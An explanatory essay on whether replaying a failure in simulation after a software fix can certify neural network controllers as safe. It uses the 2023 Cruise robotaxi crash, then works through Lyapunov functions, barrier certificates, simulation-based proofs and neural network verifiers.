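# Can simulation after a targeted fix certify that a large neural network will stay safe in untested situations?

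## What replaying a fix shows and what a certificate must show

Much of the software that now drives cars, flies drones and steers robots consists of neural networks, which are large formulas whose numbers are learned from examples rather than chosen by an engineer. When such a machine fails, its developer usually changes the software, reruns the failure in a simulator, and returns the machine to service once it behaves correctly there. Work in control theory, software testing and vehicle regulation bears on whether this procedure can certify that the machine will stay safe in untested situations.

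The robotaxi company Cruise provides a typical case. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran her over and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. A month later, Cruise submitted its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The company said that with a new software update the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident".

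Cruise's statement, taken at face value, covers one decision in one reconstructed event. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and responded by pulling out of traffic. The update changed the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses the response, and the new version stays put after the same impact. The statement doesn't establish what the new version does after a different impact, such as one with a cyclist, or whether it now stays put in a live lane after collisions where pulling over would be better.

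Cruise's sentence also concerns only the end of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the earlier seconds from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It stopped tracking her consistently about two seconds before impact. Braking when she re-entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact, but the car sped up slightly. Cruise later published another contributing factor, found by an engineering firm it had hired. Because of a map error, the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. A car with the corrected collision detection could repeat the whole approach and still satisfy Cruise's sentence.

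### Controller, state and closed loop

The controller, or policy, is the component that turns observations into actions. It can be a one-line formula or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) worked with a cart that balances a pole, a standard laboratory problem. Its state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speed at which each changes. The state of their small drone has twelve numbers, and nobody has a list that short for a San Francisco street.

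A controller and its surroundings act on each other step after step, in a cycle called a closed loop. In the October crash, as the car pulled over, resistance from the trapped pedestrian made a front wheel spin. The software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Each action changed what the software observed next, so a fix that alters one decision also alters the later observations. The recording of the original drive does not contain these new observations, so a simulator computes how the surroundings would have responded. A replay is a simulated rerun of a recorded failure with the changed software.

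A simulator's results depend on its physics. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, compared a simulated car with a real Mini Cooper in the J-turn, a 180-degree spin that starts in reverse. The change of heading agreed well in the two real runs, but the forces did not. Simulated sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt, while the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much as the real one. Replaying a failure might be reliable despite such errors if the failure depends on heading, but not if it depends on grip.

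The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system may work. Results from one domain do not automatically hold in another. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small steering networks for a simulated highway and a simulated city arterial. Of the networks trained only in clear weather, the highway one kept its lane in fog, while the arterial one left its lane in fog on every lap. A targeted fix is a change to a model or its software that is meant to correct one identified failure without changing other behaviour. Cruise's update is an example.

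### Linear and nonlinear

In a linear controller, twice the input gives twice the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Suppose that a linear controller pushes the cart with 2 newtons when the cart stands 0.1 metres off centre and the other three numbers are zero. At 0.2 metres it will push with 4 newtons, and nobody needs to run that test. The complete controller is

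force = *a* × position + *b* × cart speed + *c* × pole angle + *d* × pole speed,

so four measurements, one for each number in turn, fix *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and with them the response to every possible state. For the drone, with twelve state numbers and four rotors, there are 48 such constants, and twelve measurements of all four rotors settle them. Real machines only approximate this. A motor has a maximum force, and a swinging pole is roughly proportional in its motion only near the upright. Hence the phrase "nearly linear".

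This shortcut does not work for a neural network. Ghalan and colleagues blended each clear camera image on the arterial with a foggy image from the same spot, and calculated how far the blend shifted the network's steering on average along the route. They expressed the shift as a fraction of the steering error that would use up the car's room in its lane. With the fully foggy images, the fraction was 0.69. If the network were linear, a blend with 41% fog would have given 0.28, but it gave 1.01, just over the limit. The gap was wider with low sun, which gave 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%, where a linear network would have given 0.22. Checking only the clear and full-strength images would have missed both peaks.

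However, when the same network drove simulated laps in full fog, the car left its lane every time, even though 0.69 is within tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to the peak at intermediate strength, but the laps were in full fog. A large error on one bend, or feedback from the car's own drift, seems a more likely cause, and an average over separate images can hide either. Testing each decision in isolation is not enough to show how the car will drive when each decision affects the next image.

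### Four claims about a repaired controller

A developer who has made a fix might assert any of four things:

1. The replay claim: the replayed case now passes.
2. The family claim: a sampled family of similar cases passes.
3. The rate claim: the failure rate is below a stated number for a stated mix of situations.
4. The region claim: no state in a stated region ever leads to harm.

The claims get stronger because each covers more situations than the one before, though a later claim does not always imply an earlier one. For example, a car that fails in fewer than 1% of situations may still fail in the crash scenario that prompted the fix.

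To support a replay claim, developers should show that the old software fails in the reconstruction as it did on the road, and that the new software passes. If the old software has not been shown to fail there, a pass may only mean that the reconstruction left out whatever caused the failure. Developers can run such tests quickly. After an earlier crash, in which a Cruise car hit the back of a bus at about 10 mph, the company wrote, tested and released an update within two days. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports that the company's tests indicated "this specific issue would not recur".

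For a family claim, the developer has to state what varies, over what range, and what counts as a pass, preferably before the runs start. Cruise identified the relevant quantities in the bus crash as the positions of the two vehicles, the car's speed and the timing of the bus's braking. The J-turn study suggests how much results can change when such quantities vary. The controller had succeeded in 90.11% of its development runs, all on dry asphalt from one starting condition. Chandra Shekar and colleagues then ran it through 1,152 combinations of weather, starting condition and other settings, and accepted 195 runs, or 16.9%.

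Part of that fall comes from the test's design, because the grid also varied the speed and angle at which the controller switches from one phase of the turn to the next, and six of the twelve combinations of those settings never worked. Still, the best combination passed only 56.2% of its runs. The pass mark also mattered. Under a looser score built into the test software, one combination ranked best, with 54.2% success, but under the stricter test none of its runs completed the turn while the controller was in charge.

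Testers can also search for failures. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. One failure inside the family refutes a claim about the whole family, but a search that finds none still leaves the failure rate unknown, because it did not sample cases in proportion to how often they occur.

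For the same reason, 16.9% is not a success rate on the road. The grid contains as many runs in fog as in clear weather, unlike real roads. Estimating a success rate requires a stated probability for each kind of situation and independent random draws from that distribution. Curcio and colleagues did this for their cart and drone. They drew starting states uniformly from a defined region, added random noise for one version of the controller, and followed each run for a fixed number of steps. Their neural controllers passed, which gave 99% confidence that at most 1% of such runs would break a safety limit.

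A failure rate of one run in a hundred may be acceptable for a laboratory cart, but the relevant rates on roads are far lower. Cruise estimated that its collision software, before the fix, could produce another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its recall report contains no comparable estimate for the corrected software.

Counting runs cannot support the region claim, because the claim includes the words "no" and "ever". Ghalan and colleagues checked 133 points along the arterial, and trying ten fog strengths independently at each would make 10<sup>133</sup> combinations. The evidence has to be an argument that covers all the states at once. Engineers call such an argument a certificate when it is a checkable proof that a stated property holds for every state in a stated region, under stated assumptions. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe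 AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, likewise states that testing and simulation cannot provide formal guarantees, though they remain crucial for critical systems.

A proof's guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. For comparison with their neural controllers, Curcio and colleagues built a linear controller with a proof that it keeps the machine inside a region of safe states, provided that the machine behaves as a linear model predicts. The linear controller failed on a real drone in the wind of a powerful fan, while the neural controllers, which had only a rate claim behind them, completed the course. The neural controllers' tested regions were also larger than the proved ones, 6.14 times for the cart and 224 times for the drone. If those ratios compare volumes, as the method's objective suggests, both amount to a stretch of about 57% in each direction, and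 the drone's ratio is so much larger because its region has twelve dimensions. The proof was still correct, but it was a region claim about a model, and the drone in the wind no longer behaved as the model predicted.

### Two meanings of "certify"

The word "certify" has two meanings. In mathematics and computer science, certifying a controller means proving something about it. Ghalan and colleagues use the word this way and warn that their certificates do not approve a vehicle for road use. A regulator certifies a vehicle when it judges that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may ask for proofs, but it can also consider test results, the quality of the company's engineering and a promise to report problems.

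The newest international rules depend on this kind of judgement. A United Nations body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and their virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The draft's standard was "a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

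The argument is made mainly through the safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. A co-chair of the drafting group said, in a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

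American practice has been looser still. NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians, a wider question than what a car does after it has hit one. The agency closed the inquiry in January 2025 with a short note, *ODI Resume* (2025), which quotes Cruise's sentence about remaining stationary. The reasons it gave were the recall and that Cruise had ceased business, with none of its driving software left on public roads. Those are fair reasons to stop investigating, but the second has no bearing on whether the update worked. In a separate case about unexpected hard braking, NHTSA relied partly on Cruise's own data, which showed fewer such incidents after software updates. These data are evidence about a rate, and an authority can reasonably act on them without proof.

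The answer depends on what "certify" means. If it means proving that the network is safe throughout a region of situations, one failure in simulation after a fix can refute the claim, but passes alone cannot establish it unless something else determines the behaviour between the tested cases. Linearity does that for a small controller with a trustworthy model of its surroundings, but nothing comparable exists for a whole large driving network. If "certify" means that an authority accepts the remaining risk, simulation can count towards that decision, provided that the simulator is credible and the runs support a failure rate the authority will tolerate.

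## Proving a safe zone for a small, nearly linear controller

A closed loop does not have to be exactly linear for someone to prove a region claim about it. Consider a machine whose state is a single number x, its distance from where it should be. Without control it moves at each step to

next x = 1.2x + 0.1x³,

so any deviation from zero grows. A controller adds a push u at each step, following the rule u = −0.7x. The closed loop is then

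next x = 0.5x + 0.1x³.

The controller is linear, but the cubed term makes the loop nonlinear. This hardly matters near zero, where the cubed term is tiny (at x = 0.1, it adds 0.0001 to a linear part of 0.05), but at x = 2 it adds 0.8 to a linear part of 1.

Suppose the developer simulates the loop from 0.5, 1 and 2, and all three runs settle at zero. The run from 2 goes through 1.80, 1.48, 1.07, 0.66 and 0.36 on the way. But a run from 2.3 goes to 2.37, 2.51, 2.83, 3.69, 6.88 and 36, and one step later it is near 4,700. The developer could not have told from the first three runs where runs start to diverge.

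Algebra locates the boundary exactly. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks at every step and so proves that the system settles. Here V = x² will do. Since next x equals x times (0.5 + 0.1x²),

next V = V × (0.5 + 0.1V)².

V shrinks whenever the bracket is below 1, which happens when V is below 5, or |x| is below √5 (about 2.236). A smaller V makes the bracket smaller, so V shrinks by at least the same proportion at every later step. Starting from x = 2, the first step multiplies V by 0.9² = 0.81, so after k steps V is at most 4 × 0.81ᵏ, which tends to zero. The same argument works for all of the infinitely many starting points between −√5 and √5, without simulation.

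In control engineering, the region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system settles. In this example the proof covers the whole region, because the state stays put at √5 and moves away beyond it. Any interval from −r to r with r below √5 is also a safe zone if it contains no unsafe state.

The developer fixes the failure at 2.3 by strengthening the control to u = −0.9x. The loop becomes next x = 0.3x + 0.1x³, and the replay from 2.3 now passes, going 1.91, 1.27, 0.58, 0.19. The inequality is now 0.3 + 0.1x² < 1, so the new limit is √7, about 2.646. A start at 2.7 still fails, going 2.78, 2.98, 3.53, 5.48, 18. The fix moved the limit by about 0.41. The developer learns this from the inequality, because the replay only shows that 2.3 is inside the new limit.

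Pushing harder helps only up to a point. With u = −kx, the limit is √(10(k − 0.2)) for k up to 2.2. At k = 2.5, the loop is next x = −1.3x + 0.1x³. The replay from 2.3 no longer runs away, so it passes if the test requires only that x stay within 2.3 of zero. But small deviations now grow. A start at 0.1 goes to −0.13, then 0.17, and eventually alternates between about 1.73 and −1.73 forever. The original controller handled that start without difficulty.

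### Several variables

With several state numbers, engineers begin by linearising: at the resting state they replace the system's formula with its straight-line approximation and keep track of the remainder. They write

next x = Ax + g(x),

where x is now a list of numbers, A is a table of constants (a matrix) and g(x) is everything the approximation leaves out. In the one-variable example A is 0.5 and g(x) is 0.1x³.

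The usual Lyapunov function is quadratic, V = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of the squares and products of the state numbers. To find the weights P, the engineer picks a positive matrix Q, often the simplest one, and solves

AᵀPA − P = −Q.

This is a set of ordinary linear equations, and it has a positive solution whenever the linear part settles by itself. V then falls by xᵀQx at each step, as far as the linear part is concerned. The remainder can work against this. If g(x) is never larger than γ times the size of x in some region, V still falls there as long as

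2γ‖PA‖ + γ²‖P‖ < q,

where the double bars measure the most that a matrix can stretch a list of numbers, and q is the smallest value of xᵀQx for a list of length one. In the example P = 1, q = 0.75 and γ = 0.1x². The condition becomes γ + γ² < 0.75, so γ must be below 0.5, which is |x| < √5 again.

Showing that V falls everywhere in a box is not enough to make the box a safe zone, because a path can still leave through the side, and outside the box the inequality no longer holds. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore states Lyapunov's theorem for a set that paths cannot leave. The engineer gets such a set by taking all states with V below some level c. A path that starts there cannot get out, because V would have to rise. The largest usable c is the level at which this set first touches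 either an unsafe state or the edge of the region where the inequality holds.

Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, work out V for a small electrical circuit. The same equations describe a one-kilogram mass on a track, at position p and speed v, with a controller that applies the force −2p − 2v. Their function is

V = 1.25p² + 0.5pv + 0.375v²,

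and it falls at the rate p² + v². (Time is continuous here, so V falls smoothly and not in steps.) Suppose that the track ends at p = 3 and p = −3. The largest level set that fits is V < 9.75, a tilted ellipse. It includes every start at rest up to p = 2.79. A start at rest at 2.9 lies outside it, although the controller would pull the mass straight back from there. A state outside a proved zone need not be unsafe.

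For the same machine and controller, how much a proof leaves out depends partly on how carefully someone does the algebra. Suppose an outward force of 0.1p³ is added to the mass. A general bound, which allows the force to act in the worst direction, proves that V falls when |p| is below 1.95 but not beyond, and the proven zone shrinks to starts at rest below 1.81. But the force changes only the speed, and a bound that uses this fact restores the full ellipse, limited again by the ends of the track.

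The shape of the zone matters too. Operating limits usually come as separate ranges, such as a position between −1 and 1 and a speed between −1 and 1. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) shows that such a box can never be a safe zone for a mass that a controller moves by force. At position 1 and speed 1, the position is increasing whatever the force, so the state leaves the box. Cutting off two corners solves the problem. Suppose the sum of position and speed must also stay between −1 and 1, and the controller applies the force −2p − 3v, where p is position and v is speed. At position 1, the speed is then at most zero, so the position cannot increase. At speed 1, the position is at most zero and the force is at most −1, so the speed falls. Where the sum equals 1, it falls at the rate 2. The same reasoning applies to the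 opposite edges with the signs reversed, so no path leaves the zone.

A proved region can also be a tiny part of the box that people would naturally test. For a cart balancing a pole, Li and colleagues found a region of attraction that filled less than 1% of the box from which they drew training states. If a tester drew starting states evenly from that box, over 99% of the runs would start outside the region.

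### Barrier certificates

Lyapunov functions prove that a system settles, which is more than safety requires. A patrol drone that circles a building for ever never settles, and it may be perfectly safe. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a proof that deals with safety alone. It uses a function B of the state that is positive at unsafe states and zero or negative at the permitted starts, so that the line B = 0 lies between them. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give the conditions for a system that moves in steps:

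1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted start.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. B(next x) ≤ λB(x) at every state that is not unsafe, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1.

These conditions imply safety for all time because they keep B at or below zero along the whole path, and B is positive at all unsafe states. The path starts with B at or below zero, so its first state is not unsafe and the step condition applies. B at the next state is then at most λ times a number that is not positive, so it is again at or below zero. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

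The overcorrected controller from earlier, with k = 2.5, shows that a machine can stay safe without settling. Let the permitted starts be |x| ≤ 2 and the unsafe states |x| ≥ 2.2, and take B = x² − 4 with λ = 0. From any state with |x| < 2.2, the next state is at most about 1.80 in size, so B is negative after every step and all three conditions hold. The machine never reaches 2.2, although it swings back and forth forever and has no Lyapunov function that would prove it settles. With λ = 1 the same B would fail, because B would then never be allowed to rise, and here it rises as small deviations grow.

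The engineer does not have to compute where the paths go. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* points out that the method can therefore handle nonlinear systems, uncertainty and constraints directly. A version for random disturbances gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The hard part is finding B. If a search fails, the system may be unsafe, or the search may have been too narrow. A certificate also depends on its list of unsafe states, so a new obstacle can invalidate it. Lv and colleagues set out to repair certificates in this case.

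### When simulations amount to a proof

A finite number of simulations can also prove a region claim, if the developer knows how fast neighbouring paths can separate. *Verification Using Simulation* (2006) and Donzé and Maler, in *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, develop this idea. Take one simulated run and measure its margin, the distance from the path to the nearest unsafe state. Then bound its sensitivity, the largest factor by which a small gap at the start can grow along the way. Every start within

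radius = margin ÷ sensitivity

of the simulated one is safe as well, because its path cannot drift far enough to use up the margin. When such neighbourhoods cover all the permitted starts, the runs together are a proof.

The replay from 2.3 can serve as an example. For the fixed loop, next x = 0.3x + 0.1x³, the gap between two neighbouring states grows at each step by at most the steepest slope of this formula between them, and the slope at x is 0.3 + 0.3x². Start with all states within 0.1 of 2.3, and at each step multiply the radius by the steepest slope inside the current band:

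| Step | Replayed path | Radius that contains all neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.907 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 1.265 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| 4 | 0.194 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.069 |

The band widens by a factor of about three and a half and then closes, so the one replay, together with the slope formula, proves that every start from 2.2 to 2.4 settles. The replay alone proves this only for 2.3. The same calculation fails with an initial radius of 0.2, because the computed band extends past 3.6 by the fifth step, even though every start within that radius does settle. Splitting the interval and simulating each part solves this problem.

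Duggirala and colleagues turned this into a general procedure. The user supplies a discrepancy function, a formula that gives an upper bound on the distance between two paths at any time and shrinks to zero as their starting points come together. The program covers the permitted starting points with balls, simulates a path from the centre of each, and widens that path by the bound. If the widened path avoids all unsafe states, the program removes that ball from the list to check. If the widened path lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some moment, the program reports a failure. Otherwise, it tries again with balls half the size.

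Duggirala and colleagues proved that whichever verdict the program gives is correct, and that it always finishes if a positive margin separates the system's paths from the unsafe states. Without that margin, it may keep splitting forever.

The number of simulation runs needed rises steeply as the safety margin shrinks. In *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, Fan and Mitra (2015) tested a robot arm with four state variables and a limit on its angle. With the limit at 3, five runs proved the arm safe. The proof took nine runs at a limit of 2.5, 29 at 2.17 and 161 at 2.15. The arm was unsafe at 2.14, which took 45 runs to find, and at 2.1, which took one. The number of runs also rises steeply as the set of starting states widens. For a seven-variable model of a fixed-wing drone, one run covered a starting set of diameter 20, but diameter 40 took 257 runs and diameter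 50 took 24,001.

A loose sensitivity bound means more simulation runs are needed. For Duggirala and colleagues' circuit, the crudest valid bound assumes that the gap between two paths always grows at the fastest conceivable rate, so after ten seconds the gap could be nearly five trillion times its initial size. The paths actually converge, and the Lyapunov function given above for this circuit shows that the gap never exceeds about 2.1 times its initial size. One short safety question took 70 runs with the crude bound and 10 with a bound from the Lyapunov function.

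Fan and Mitra reduced this waste by computing a separate growth rate for each short stretch of a run, much as in the table above. They also found that changing coordinates can tighten the bound a great deal. For a simple oscillating system, their bound grows exponentially in the original coordinates but stays at √3 indefinitely in better chosen ones.

Such a calculation is a proof only if the error in its sensitivity estimate has a known bound. Donzé and Maler estimated sensitivity from the slope along the simulated path. This is exact when the system is linear apart from added constants, but otherwise it leaves an error that grows with the square of the radius. In the original loop, the slope at 2 is 1.7, so a start at 2.1 has an estimated gap of 0.170 after one step, while the true gap is 0.176. For a start at 2.2, the estimate is 0.340 and the true gap is 0.365, an error about four times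 as large. Donzé and Maler say they had no formal proof for their nonlinear examples because they had no bound on this error.

The simulator also makes errors. Duggirala and colleagues used a simulator that returns a small box guaranteed to contain the true path at each moment. In their experiments, Fan and Mitra used an ordinary solver and treated its error setting as if it were a guaranteed bound, so their theorem is rigorous but their reported results are slightly less so.

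These proofs also cover only a limited time, unlike a barrier certificate. Donzé and Maler describe how to remove this limit. If, by some later moment, all the paths are back inside the region they have already covered, the same argument applies again from there, so the proof holds forever.

### Counting the runs

Suppose each of the n state variables can start anywhere between 0 and 1, every run has a margin of 0.1, and we know only a bound on the system's sensitivity. Donzé and Maler cite the best possible arrangement of starting points, a grid with m points along each side, one at the centre of each cell. Every possible start is within 1/(2m) of a simulated one, measured by the largest difference in any one variable. The neighbourhoods cover the box when sensitivity ÷ (2m) is at most 0.1, so m must be at least five times the sensitivity. The grid has mⁿ points.

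If the gap between neighbouring paths never grows, the sensitivity is 1 and m is 5. If the gap grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the sensitivity after 50 steps is 1.1⁵⁰, about 117, and m is 587.

| Growth of gaps | Sensitivity | Runs for 2 variables | Runs for 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25 | 9.8 million |
| 1.1 per step, 50 steps | 117 | about 345,000 | about 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.1 per step, 100 steps | about 13,800 | about 4.7 billion | about 2 × 10⁴⁸ |

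At a billion runs per second, 5 × 10²⁷ runs would take about 150 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Yet growth by a factor of 1.1 per step is not extreme. In the original cubic loop, gaps near x = 2 grow by a factor of 1.7 in a single step, although they close again later.

The grid is the worst case, and known structure can greatly reduce the number of runs. If the developer knows that the closed loop is linear, apart from added constants, eleven runs settle the ten-variable problem for any number of steps, because one baseline run and one run for each variable determine every other path. Also, only variables that differ at the start add to the grid. Donzé and Maler tested a random system of this kind with 50 variables, only two of which varied at the start. One run proved it safe with the unsafe boundary at 2.6. They then moved the boundary to 2.5. At a coarse tolerance,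 25 runs did not settle whether the system was safe, and at a finer tolerance the program found a failing start after 63 runs.

Nonlinear systems fall in between. When Duggirala and colleagues checked groups of simulated vehicles, each with four state variables, the number of runs doubled with every vehicle added, from 32 for three vehicles to 256 for six. For connected water tanks, it rose much more slowly, from 16 runs for 12 tanks to 124 for 30.

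### Linearity is not the only condition

Known dynamics, bounded disturbance and few variables matter at least as much as linearity when proving a controller safe. The cubic loop is nonlinear, yet the proof finds its exact boundary. Curcio and colleagues had a proof for their linear drone controller, but it still failed in the fan's wind.

Known dynamics means that the formula for the machine is right, including its limits. At x = 2.3, the fixed controller applies a push of 2.07. If the motor cannot push harder than 1.5, the state goes from 2.3 to 2.48 and keeps growing. The safe zone then ends at about 2.20 under both the original rule and the fixed one, so the fix does not enlarge it. The proof that gave √7 remains correct for a machine with a stronger motor. The fixed controller would also pass the replay in a simulator that leaves out the motor's limit, so the simulation would agree with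 the proof even though both were wrong about the machine.

When a system has a simulator but no formula, the sensitivity bound has to come from data. *DRYVR* (2017) presents a tool that learns a discrepancy function from simulated runs alone. According to *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017), a few dozen runs are enough for nearly 100% correctness on typical automotive models. However, a bound learned this way holds only with some probability, and so does any conclusion that rests on it. *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (2018) also offers a sampling method for estimating sensitivity, and warns that the method's lack of a formal guarantee may be a risk in safety-critical uses.

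The proof also needs a maximum size for disturbances, such as gusts or bumps. Suppose an outside push of up to 0.3 acts on the original cubic loop at every step. The interval from −r to r is then a safe zone only if 0.5r + 0.1r³ + 0.3 is at most r, which holds for r between about 0.66 and 1.83. Without the push, the guaranteed limit was 2.236. If the push can exceed about 0.43, no safe zone exists, because a steady push of that size makes the state grow without limit even if it starts at zero. The fixed rule tolerates pushes up to about 0.71, an improvement that the replay from 2.3 could not have shown.

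Proofs from simulation have the same problem. Fan and Mitra extended their bound to systems with varying inputs by adding a term for the accumulated difference between two input histories. If gaps grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, pushes of 0.0001 per step can add up to 0.116 over 50 steps, which exceeds the margin of 0.1.

Covering a box with runs becomes impractical at around ten variables if gaps grow, as the table shows. Methods that reason about whole ranges of states at once can handle more. The 2018 sampling paper also gives a method for enclosing all reachable states. Given the sensitivity bounds, its computation grows at most in proportion to the number of variables. Estimating those bounds by sampling takes much more computation, because the suggested number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. Harapanahalli and Coogan certified safe zones for systems with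 neural network controllers and more than 50 state variables.

The difficulty of checking the network itself can depend more on its number of inputs than on its number of neurons, the simple units that make it up. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that, for two kinds of network, the work of checking a property grows polynomially with the number of neurons but exponentially with the number of inputs. A cart-and-pole controller has four inputs, while a network that steers by camera has one for every pixel.

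## Proving safety for neural network controllers, and what stops it in large models

The proofs for small controllers all depend on an inequality that holds at every state in a region, for example that V is lower at the next step. If a computer program, called a neural network verifier, can prove the same inequality for a neural network, the same conclusion follows, even if the network is too complex for a person to work through by hand.

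### Bounding a network over a whole region

Most of the networks in this work consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). The network is linear as long as no neuron switches between on and off, so it consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges. Within one piece, a few measurements determine the network's behavior, as they do for a linear controller. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and although many of them can never occur, there are still too many others to list.

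The cubic loop's fixed controller becomes a small ReLU network once its motor has a limit. It pushes with −0.9x, and the motor cannot push harder than 1.5. Two neurons reproduce this exactly:

u = 1.5 − ReLU(0.9x + 1.5) + ReLU(0.9x − 1.5).

The simplest way to bound a network's output is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range. The ranges can be too wide because the method treats terms as independent even when they come from the same input. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts each term between 0 and 1, so the difference comes out as anything between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x in half halves the error, giving bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 on each piece. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 1,000 pieces.

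The two-neuron controller has the same problem. When x is above 5/3, both neurons are on, the two 0.9x terms cancel, and the push is −1.5. For x between 1.5 and 2, the push lies between −1.5 and −1.35, but interval arithmetic gives a wider range, −1.8 to −1.05.

Linear bounds avoid much of this by keeping x as a symbol. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, so the difference is x − x = 0, with no cutting at all. Error enters only at neurons that could be either on or off. If such a neuron's input z runs from l (negative) to h (positive), the verifier encloses ReLU(z) between two straight lines:

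αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

If x now lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier treats the two terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) as separate neurons, the lower bound is αx − (0.5x + 0.5). With the slope α at 0 or 1, this bound falls as low as −1, no better than interval arithmetic. With α at 0.5, it is −0.5 everywhere. If the verifier cuts the region at 0, where the neurons switch, the lower bound is exactly 0 on both halves. Good choices of slope and cutting point can therefore save a great deal of computation.

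Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, applies these ideas to controllers. It first searches for a counterexample, a state that breaks the inequality. If it finds none, it passes linear bounds backwards from the network's output to its input. This pass takes about as long as one step of the gradient calculation used in training. If the bounds are too loose to prove the inequality, the verifier splits the region and tries again on each part, handling tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the result is "unknown", which is not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

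This kind of verifier accepts any calculation built from standard operations, so the engineer can use it to check the neural network controller, the machine's equations and the Lyapunov function together as a single formula.

### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

In 2017 Katz, Barrett, Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer, who built the early verifier Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In the worst case, checking whether a counterexample exists is as hard as a large family of search problems that nobody knows how to solve without exponential time.

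Proving safety can be hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input is 0 for false or 1 for true. For the clause "a or c or not b", the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) gives 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network's output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, one per clause, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A few more neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the output never reaches 1 therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution.

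*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so the set also exposes bugs in verifiers.

The theorem covers the worst case, and a trained controller may not resemble a logic puzzle. The puzzle's variables are the network's inputs, and adding more of them makes it harder, which is consistent with the earlier result that inputs can matter more than neurons.

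The test case has historically been ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, single checks took seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks. Two of its participants now build harder problems from ACAS Xu checks, because they consider many established tests too easy or too hard to distinguish modern verifiers.

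Each ACAS Xu check covers one decision, so it can show that the network never gives a certain advisory in a certain range of situations, but not that the aircraft stay apart.

### From one decision to a closed loop

To track a closed loop over time, a verifier starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the network can take from them, bounds the states those actions can lead to, and repeats the calculation from the resulting set. The computed set contains every state the machine can actually reach at each step, so if it never includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the period the calculation covers.

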